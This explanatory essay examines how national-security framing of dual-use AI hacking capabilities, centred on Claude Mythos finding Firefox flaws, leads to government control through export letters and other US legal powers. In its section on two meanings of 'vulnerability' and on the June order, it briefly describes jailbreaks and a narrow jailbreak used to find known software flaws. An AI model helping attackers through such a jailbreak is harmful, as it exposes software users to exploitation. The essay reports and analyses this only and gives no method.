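# How national-security claims about AI become state control over its deployment

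## What does it mean to frame an AI capability as a national-security threat?

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it. A company that makes a web browser can have such a model search the browser's code for flaws an attacker could exploit, then repair them. An attacker can run the same search on the same code and use the results to break in. Skills like this, which serve both harmless and harmful ends, are called dual-use. Governments and some of the companies that build the models have begun to describe certain dual-use skills as threats to national security. This description can shift decisions about who may use a model from the developer, its customers and the legislature to the executive branch.

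In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let Mozilla try an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser. Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about). An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), measured how often the model could turn flaws in an older version of Firefox into working attack code. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. According to the paper, the ability came with general improvements in coding and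 reasoning, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

Anthropic sells the model, so its figures deserve some caution. But Mozilla did ship the fixes, and The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had confirmed that the model can carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that a top human researcher couldn't have found, so the model's novelty was its speed.

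In a post on the safeguards of a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that for much security work, context distinguishes the defender from the attacker, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. The code itself contains neither fact. I suspect this is why an argument about a dual-use skill so easily becomes an argument about access. When the content of a request doesn't settle the matter, the remaining option is to sort the people who make requests. Timing adds a further difficulty, because an attacker who finds the same flaw as a defender can still exploit it until a patch reaches users. By late May 2026, volunteers and companies had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

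### Two things called a "vulnerability"

The word "vulnerability" has two meanings in this debate, and a speaker who switches between them can make a danger sound much bigger or smaller than it is. It can mean a flaw in ordinary software, like the bugs in Firefox, or a weakness in an AI model's own safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to block them. A jailbreak gets the model to help anyway. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of such help, while a narrow one unlocks only a little.

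Saying that a model "has a vulnerability" in this second sense leaves open what an attacker gains from it. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks measures the gain against what attackers can already do with other tools. Its worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as serious. If the model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Mozilla's experience fits this approach, since an elite human could have found each of the 271 flaws, but no team could have found them so fast. The measure seems sensible, though it is also convenient for a developer whose rivals sell comparable models.

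The US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline involved both meanings. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials feared a jailbreak would let adversaries use the models to find software flaws. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a narrow jailbreak that had been used to find a few minor software flaws, all already known.

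### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists had a theory of national-security claims long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue, a process they called securitization. Somebody presents the issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it.

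Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes securitization theory. An actor, usually a person or body with authority, such as a minister, claims that a threat endangers the survival of something. The theorists call the thing to be protected the referent object; often it is the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or an animal species. An audience, which may be the public or a small political or military elite, accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the actor can take an exceptional measure that the normal rules would not have allowed. Buzan and his co-authors call the actor's attempt a "securitizing move" and speak of securitization only when the audience has agreed.

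A company's statement can contain some parts of a national-security framing without the others. When Anthropic announced restricted access to Mythos Preview, it warned that such capabilities could empower adversaries of the United States and its allies, and called the problem a security priority for democratic states. This case has an actor, something to protect and a threat, but no exceptional measure, because any company may limit sales of its own product. The same warning from a minister with the legal power to forbid the product would come much closer to having all the parts.

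The theorists borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that saying something can also be a way of doing it, as when a person gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver wrote that an official who calls something a matter of security likewise claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the threat. He thought it was hard to prevent those in power from using the label to gain control of an issue for their own ends.

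Officials can securitize an issue by persuading people that it is a threat, whether or not it is. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the scholarly literature, opens with George W. Bush's success in convincing most Americans that Saddam Hussein held ready stocks of weapons of mass destruction, which he did not have. People can also live calmly with a large danger. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments securitized terrorism after 2001. The fact that officials have securitized AI hacking therefore doesn't show how dangerous it is. Critics of securitization may still accept that a danger is real. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, grants that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, deserves security attention in some respects, but objects that a small group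 increasingly decides who may use the models, when and on what terms.

The theory is weakest on the audience, because Buzan and his co-authors left it vague who has to agree and how a researcher would know that they had. One way to address this is to separate moral support from formal support. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. Executive action on AI is a harder case, since an agency acting under a statute passed years earlier may need no new agreement from anyone. The security scholar Rita Floyd drops the requirement that an audience approve. On her account, securitization has happened when an actor declares a threat, that actor or someone under its instruction then changes its behaviour, and the actor cites the threat to justify the change. The threat also need not be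 to survival. Her version fits an agency's order to a single company better than the original does, but it counts many more things as securitization.

A security claim can also be used to argue against state control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible case against regulating it, because any rule that slows domestic companies looks like help to a rival. Major AI companies adopted that language in their 2025 submissions to the US government's AI Action Plan. Whichever way it is used, a security claim makes ordinary bargaining over a policy look irresponsible. Whether the state then tightens or loosens control depends on whether the speaker identifies the threat as the technology itself or as losing the race to build it.

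### Threat, risk or ordinary politics

Officials can also talk about danger without calling for exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish three ways of talking, in a table they adapted from research on climate policy. In plainer words, the three are:

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
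| What the speaker describes | Direct harm that endangers the existence of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, weighed against other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

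Officials can frame an AI model that finds flaws in browsers in three ways. In the threat-based framing, they say that a hostile state will use the model to attack the country's networks, so access must end immediately. In the risk-based framing, they say that models like this make attacks more likely, so developers should test them before release and leave a margin for error. In ordinary politics, they treat the model as one more product, with benefits and drawbacks that a legislature can debate.

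To see which framing American institutions use, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 US texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, CNN, and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "militarization", counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and then read the passages in context.

The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission wrote about China as a rival, while the White House wrote about hazards to manage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions'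 mandates. They also consider whether it follows the party in power, with threats more prominent under Trump and risks under Biden, but judge the evidence inconclusive. Two texts fitted ordinary politics. Most of the technical organisations framed humanity as being in danger, while the government texts framed the nation that way.

In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's counts for the whole collection, the code "regulation" appears with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a difference they do not dwell on. "Risk" is used about three times as often as "threat", which explains some of the gap, but even per use, "regulation" appears with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". "Control" also appears more with "risk", 106 times against 14. They do not specify what kind of control those passages concern, so this count is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that talk of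 risk favors less intervention than talk of threat.

The study selected government texts that discussed AI alongside security, technological risk or emerging threats, so it cannot show how common security language is in official talk about AI generally. A commission set up to study national security, for example, will naturally write about the military. Because the method examines only what speakers wrote, and not whether any audience agreed, it can detect securitizing moves but not completed securitizations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research. Their recommendation that governments manage AI as a risk, and eventually as ordinary politics, goes beyond what word counts can establish.

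A newer study, Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), found a similar pattern in vocabulary. It mapped which terms occur near one another in official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" was the best-connected term, and "safety" was closest to engineering words such as "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability". The agreement between the two studies is weaker than it looks because both include Biden's 2023 order. Neither covers the events of 2026, and the wording of published policy is an uncertain guide to what an agency will do when it believes there is an emergency.

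Risk-based framing can make insecurity feel permanent, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede. An enemy can be defeated and an emergency can end, but there will always be some risk that a model helps an attacker, so a precaution justified by risk has no obvious end date. Change can also come in small steps that nobody announces as exceptional. Elif Davutoğlu gives examples in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*: defence units experiment with frontier models, agencies seek early access, and officials consult AI executives about risk. She argues that none of these steps looks like militarization, but together they bring the models inside the national-security system.

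### Function creep and two other failures

Function creep is the use of a power or system for purposes other than the one that justified it, and it is more likely when the power or system outlasts that purpose. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), gives a tighter definition for data systems, calling it an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what the system properly does. The change is imperceptible because each extension looks like a little more of the same, and only afterwards is it clear that the system now does a different job, which nobody openly debated. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that this makes creep sound like an accident, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and people should expect it.

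Function creep can happen with legal powers as well as databases. If officials gained the power to withdraw dangerous models and later used it to punish a developer over an unrelated contract, that would be function creep, even if the original danger had been real.

Critics of security claims often confuse function creep with two other problems. First, the claim may be false, because the model cannot do what officials or its developer say it can, or because attackers could already do the same with other tools. The relevant evidence is tests of the model and comparisons with its rivals. Second, the claim may be true but the response poorly suited to the threat. For example, the model may help attackers, but the government's order may leave an equally capable rival on sale or take the tool away from the people who patch software. To find that mistake, one has to ask what attackers and defenders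 would do once the order took effect, which more testing of the model would not show. RUSI raises this second kind of objection when it worries that attention to frontier models may crowd out basic protections, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

Function creep, by contrast, shows up in later records of whom officials used the power against and what reasons they gave. The three failures also call for different remedies. Independent testing guards against false claims, and a duty to consider narrower options guards against measures that fit badly. The usual protections against function creep are purpose limitation rules, which let officials use a power only for the purpose stated when they received it, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

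Exaggeration, later misuse and pretext each need separate proof. If a developer shows that a reported jailbreak was trivial, the claim about it was exaggerated, but officials did not necessarily have another motive. Similarly, misuse of a power in its fifth year does not mean that somebody invented the original danger. The hardest case to classify is pretext, in which an official knowingly makes a false claim to obtain a power for some other end. It differs from mission creep because the stated purpose was never the real one. To establish pretext, an investigator needs evidence of what the official knew and wanted at the time.

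## Who makes these claims, and what do they stand to gain?

Almost everyone who warns about AI has mixed motives, which makes it hard to prove that a warning is a pretext. The companies behind the best-known warnings sell the models they warn about. The security agencies that want limits on the models also want to use them. Rival companies gain when a competitor's product leaves the market. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lose if governments decide that such releases are too risky. These interests don't make a warning false, but they affect how much an outsider should trust it without other evidence.

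### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it, for example to generate fake news stories (Synced, 2019). Over the next nine months OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, the last with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

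In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the post that accompanied the last version, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI gave the small difference as a reason to publish. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases.

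This may have been a false alarm, or the delay may have worked, though the delay can't explain much because other people could build the model. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. More likely, GPT-2 gave spammers and propagandists little they didn't already have. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably.

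On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if abilities like the model's spread. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

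Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's evidence. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had known the details in April. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in 2019, because its fear was about what people might choose to do with fluent text.

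Anthropic also made a policy argument in its April announcement. It wrote that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, that governments had an essential role in keeping that lead, and that the company was already discussing the model with US officials.

### Amodei's case for a power to block models

Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have missed them, but he thought Mythos had changed that. He now wanted the government to treat the most capable models as it treats aircraft, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a power to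 block or reverse the release of models that fail.

He attached two conditions. The power should cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It should also come with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic (2026) spelled out how this could work in its Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In one design, an agency could act only on listed violations: a missing report, an evaluator who lacked independence, skill, time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place.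 The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

To prevent abuse, the framework suggests several safeguards that legislators could combine, and Anthropic did not insist on any one of them. Legislators could require the agency to sue, so that a court decides. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Legislators could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and let developers challenge its measures through a fast court review.

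Two days after the essay appeared, the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline by a quite different route, an export-control order.

### Disclosure, marketing or a bid for favourable rules

The best argument that such warnings are sincere starts with Anthropic's willingness to limit its own business. It withheld its most capable model from general sale and proposed rules that would bind it. The flaws it reported were real. Some independent observers agreed with its caution. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, supports the plan to give the software industry time to prepare. Amodei presents openness about risk as a duty and rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing.

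Sceptics could say that a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also claiming it is the best on the market. Anthropic's April announcement set the security findings beside benchmark results in which Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several coding tasks. Some of the lost revenue was temporary, since partners would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input and $125 per million of output once the free credits ran out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* describes Mythos as the centrepiece of a lobbying agenda: in a May policy paper Anthropic called it a "wake-up call" and argued for tighter export controls, laws against copying models through their outputs, and faster government adoption of American AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on the day of Amodei's essay that critics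 would call it a marketing ploy. But marketing is a better explanation for warnings to corporate security teams than for warnings to the public, since frightening people is unlikely to attract them as customers. One critic in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) blames Amodei for public hostility that makes business harder for AI companies generally.

The most politically weighty charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg. Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an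 Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

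This is a fairly strong defence against the claim about startups. It is weaker against the charge about open-weight models, which the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* puts first. *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Some provisions of Anthropic's framework would fall harder on open weights. Regulators would judge a model with its safeguards on, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Regulators could also limit access to a deployed model, but no order can recall copies that people already hold, so for open weights the decisive moment would come before release.

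In July, Amodei confirmed that he wants the same mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and academia (Quartz, 2026). These rules would appeal both to a company that wanted to weaken open-weight rivals and to one that sincerely worried about model weights that can't be withdrawn once released, so the text of the proposal can't establish motive.

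### Agencies, competitors and open-weight developers

Security agencies can most credibly claim to know things that others don't, because they collect intelligence on hostile states and defend government networks. They also gain authority and budgets when a threat looks large, and they have begun to depend on the models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, while the defence department fights the company in court. An agency that uses a tool in attacks knows first-hand how dangerous it is, but also has a reason to keep it from everyone else. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security bodies to ensure that no company could disable or alter an AI system they rely on, according to Just Security's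 *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Competitors are useful critics because they have the skill and the motive to find faults in a rival's product, but they have much less reason to publicise the same faults in their own. The June order followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Just Security. Amazon had commercial reasons both to raise them and to keep quiet, since it sells its own models but also sells access to Anthropic's.

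Developers who use security language to argue against regulation may also want government contracts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the story of a race with China to seek military partnerships and less regulation, though it acknowledges that some people who tell the story believe it. In the article, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

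Open-weight developers gain if the danger looks small, but their best argument doesn't depend on its size. They argue that defenders need tools that no company or government can switch off. In June, for example, the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Critics reply that attackers would also keep their access, because nobody can recall a released model, even if it turns out to be as dangerous as they feared.

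### Threat inflation

People who warn of threats may stand to gain from doing so, and the fullest statement of this worry predates modern AI. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) borrowed the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it means an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

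Their model case is the run-up to the Iraq War, when officials made claims that the public could not check and newspapers repeated them. *The New York Times* reported, based on anonymous officials' accounts, that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the report on television as support. Officials also used the term "weapons of mass destruction" to group the terrible but unlikely threat of nuclear weapons with the likelier but far less destructive threat of chemical and biological ones.

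Brito and Watkins saw the same habits in the cybersecurity debate. An influential 2008 commission declared that America was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. Its evidence included hundreds of thousands of daily probes of defence department computers, which Brito and Watkins likened to trying doorknobs to see whether they are locked. Senators justified bills with press stories that relied on anonymous officials, and security contractors stood to profit from the alarm. Brito and Watkins accepted that the threats were real but wanted verifiable evidence for each one, even if the government had to declassify some of it. They also wanted regulators to show that markets had failed, consider alternatives and weigh costs against benefits. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, rejected their conclusions.

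The argument applies to some claims about AI more than others. Developers' claims about hacking are better supported than the claims of 2008, because software makers have confirmed and repaired many of the flaws. Their claims about other dangers have weaker support. Amodei's essay moves from Mythos to biological weapons and AI systems that escape control, and the demonstrated danger of hacking makes the undemonstrated ones seem more credible. He does distinguish them, writing that biological risks "may soon follow", and Anthropic's framework would test for each risk separately. Applying Brito and Watkins's standard also requires judging the evidence for each risk separately.

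Their account of who profits also needs adjusting for AI developers. A security contractor sells protection from a threat that somebody else creates, and it loses nothing if the government overreacts. An AI developer sells the thing it calls dangerous, so exaggerating the danger can stop its sales, as it did Anthropic's for 18 days. Developers therefore have a reason to play down specific dangers as well as to play up general ones. In April Anthropic stressed how powerful Mythos was, and in June how trivial the reported jailbreak was. Both statements can be true, since even a powerful model can have a narrow jailbreak, but each suited the company at the time.

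The market-failure case for regulating AI may be stronger than the one Brito and Watkins examined. They doubted that companies need rules to protect their own secrets, because a company that loses its secrets suffers the loss itself. They found the argument more plausible where a user's infected computer harms other people. Similarly, attackers could use an AI model to break into a hospital that isn't the developer's customer. A market failure would justify some rule, but Brito and Watkins would still ask whether a shutdown was the best one available.

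### Does security language win public support?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether describing AI as a national-security threat makes people more willing to have the state control it. The closest is a survey experiment that the Centre for the Governance of AI reported in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Americans read either a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, an appeal to common humanity, or no article. They then judged proposals for more military investment in AI and more cooperation with China. The messages mostly changed little. The nationalist argument had no clear effect, but the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The survey included no questions about control of AI companies or models.

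Polls hint that security framing may be a poor way to win public support. On 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the order against Anthropic, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The questions described different policies in different formats, so the gap may have little to do with the word "security". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's risks to jobs and children moved them most, and human extinction least.

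Public support for building AI weapons rises when a foreign rival is developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults, in which support for AI-enabled military weapons rose from 39% to 53% if another country was developing them.

Outside AI, Snider, Shandler and colleagues, in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, randomly exposed 1,022 Israelis to simulated cyberattacks, some lethal and some not, to test how this affected support for intrusive security policies. Other studies have linked cyberattacks to support for regulation, but some scholars doubt that simulated attacks predict how people react to real ones.

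In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, respondents on average preferred government to private authority over AI in workplaces, policing and the military. The public may therefore need little persuading, in which case the people making security claims mainly need to persuade the few officials who already hold a power they can use.

### The price of disclosure

If telling the government about a dangerous capability or a jailbreak may lead to a shutdown, a developer has a reason to investigate less, describe its findings mildly or keep quiet. With GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI could publish its partners' work on propaganda without much fear that officials would withdraw the model.

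Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, publicly blamed the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, though he also condemned the order as an escalation. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say less.

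It is hard to tell whether developers have withheld findings, because an undisclosed finding leaves no public trace. Anthropic, at least, kept warning about AI, and Amodei called for mandatory testing again in July, after the government had restored the models. But this is weak evidence about the incentive to withhold findings, because a developer could keep publishing essays about catastrophe while becoming more guarded about jailbreaks. The trigger in June was a particular fault that another company had reported, not a general warning.

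Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and would exempt those reports from public-records laws. It would also penalize false statements, protect employees who report problems from retaliation, and have independent evaluators examine the models. These provisions would make it riskier for developers to stay silent. But a developer that reported a significant danger of catastrophe could still lose the right to sell its model, because the framework lists such a finding in the developer's own risk assessment as a ground for blocking the model.

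## Which legal powers can a claim of danger unlock?

A warning about an AI model has no legal force until an official uses a legal power to act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the US Congress has never given the government broad authority over AI. Officials therefore have to rely on powers from laws about exports, foreign threats, wartime production and government purchasing.

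A claim of danger usually becomes state control in six steps, and the chipmaker Nvidia went through all of them in 2022. Officials claimed that Nvidia's best AI chips could strengthen the Chinese and Russian armed forces. The Commerce Department formally found that this risk existed, which is grounds for a restriction under export law. It then sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to China and Russia. Nvidia complied and told its investors. Within weeks, the letter served as a precedent for a public rule covering comparable chips from any maker.

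Most of these laws require a finding about risk, and the officials who want to use the power make that finding themselves.

### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS ordinarily controls an item by listing it, which means publishing a technical description. Any company whose product fits the description needs a licence to export it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could list AI models this way in a holding category for new items, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government.

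A separate provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, has the president lead several departments in identifying emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security". They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. They must also invite public comment. The commerce secretary then controls the technology, if necessary through interim measures such as telling one company that it needs a licence. On a natural reading, the technology must be identified first, so a company told that it needs a licence before that happens would have a good argument in court.

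Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law as something the export regulations lack, but the secretary also may not use section 4817 on any technology that protection covers.

BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a stated activity. BIS sends these letters under its end-use rules, which concern what a buyer might do with an item. It must find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve a listed purpose, such as making weapons of mass destruction or helping the military intelligence services of China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, often before a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler,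 the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, don't have to approve a letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer, US law treats this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export, even if the code never leaves the country. The rule doesn't apply if the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a model can shut out some of the people who built it.

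### Why officials reach for export law first

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of this. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, as one of Anthropic's customers has done over the June letter, but not just that officials weighed the evidence badly. A company accused of breaking an export control has a right to a formal hearing before Commerce fines it, but a company that only receives a letter does not.

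Confidentiality adds to the advantage because competitors and customers may never see the letter or the reasons for it, so they can't point out errors in the reasoning or the same fault in a rival's product. The recipient also has a strong incentive to obey while it contests the letter, since wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Defenders of the exemption can argue that a public proposal would give foreign buyers months to stock up. That is a good reason for secrecy about chips but a weaker one for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Nobody can stockpile access to such a model, although a hostile user could do a lot of damage with it during a comment period. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress repeal the exemption as unnecessary, while keeping judicial review from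 interfering with foreign policy. The earlier export statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, had the same exemption but declared that the public should have a chance to comment where practicable. Congress kept the exemption in the 2018 Act but left that declaration out of the corresponding section.

### The other statutes

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate materials and demand information from industry. It suits a government that wants more of a product. To control how a product reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. That finding fits poorly with a model alleged to be dangerous because too many people can use it.

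The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The Act reaches services more easily than export law does, and the Treasury has used it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act protects informational materials, which could plausibly include the text a language model writes, and Harvard Law Review points out that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Supreme Court has also limited the Act's reach by ruling that it does not authorise tariffs.

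Two procurement statutes let agencies exclude a supplier whose products create a supply-chain risk, which broadly means that somebody could sabotage or subvert them. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252 the defence secretary can do this for sensitive military systems, and under 41 U.S.C. 4713 any agency head can do it for information technology. Neither statute bans sales to private customers, though defence contractors may drop an excluded supplier to be safe. Both require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, which the rules on is-informed letters do not require. Anthropic has challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in court.

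Agencies can also write conditions into their contracts without a finding of danger, for example that a developer must permit every lawful use of its model. A company can refuse, but it then loses the agency as a customer.

| Power | What officials must find | Who decides | Published reasons | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export listing | The item needs control for security or foreign policy | Commerce | Yes, in a public rule | Constitutional claims, or claims that Commerce exceeded the statute |
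| Interim control on emerging technology | The technology is essential to national security | Commerce, after a process the president leads | Public comment on the technology; the letter can be private | Same as for listing |
| Is-informed letter under end-use rules | Unacceptable risk of a listed use or user | Commerce (BIS) | No | Same as for listing |
| Defense Production Act | The order serves national defence; scarcity too, for civilian distribution | President or a delegate | Rules yes, individual orders often not | Ordinary suits, with much deference |
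| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An emergency over a largely foreign threat | President | Yes, though evidence may be secret | Ordinary suits, with much deference |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Significant supply-chain risk, no milder option | Defence secretary or a military department's secretary | Officials may withhold them | None in bid protests or federal court if officials withhold reasons |
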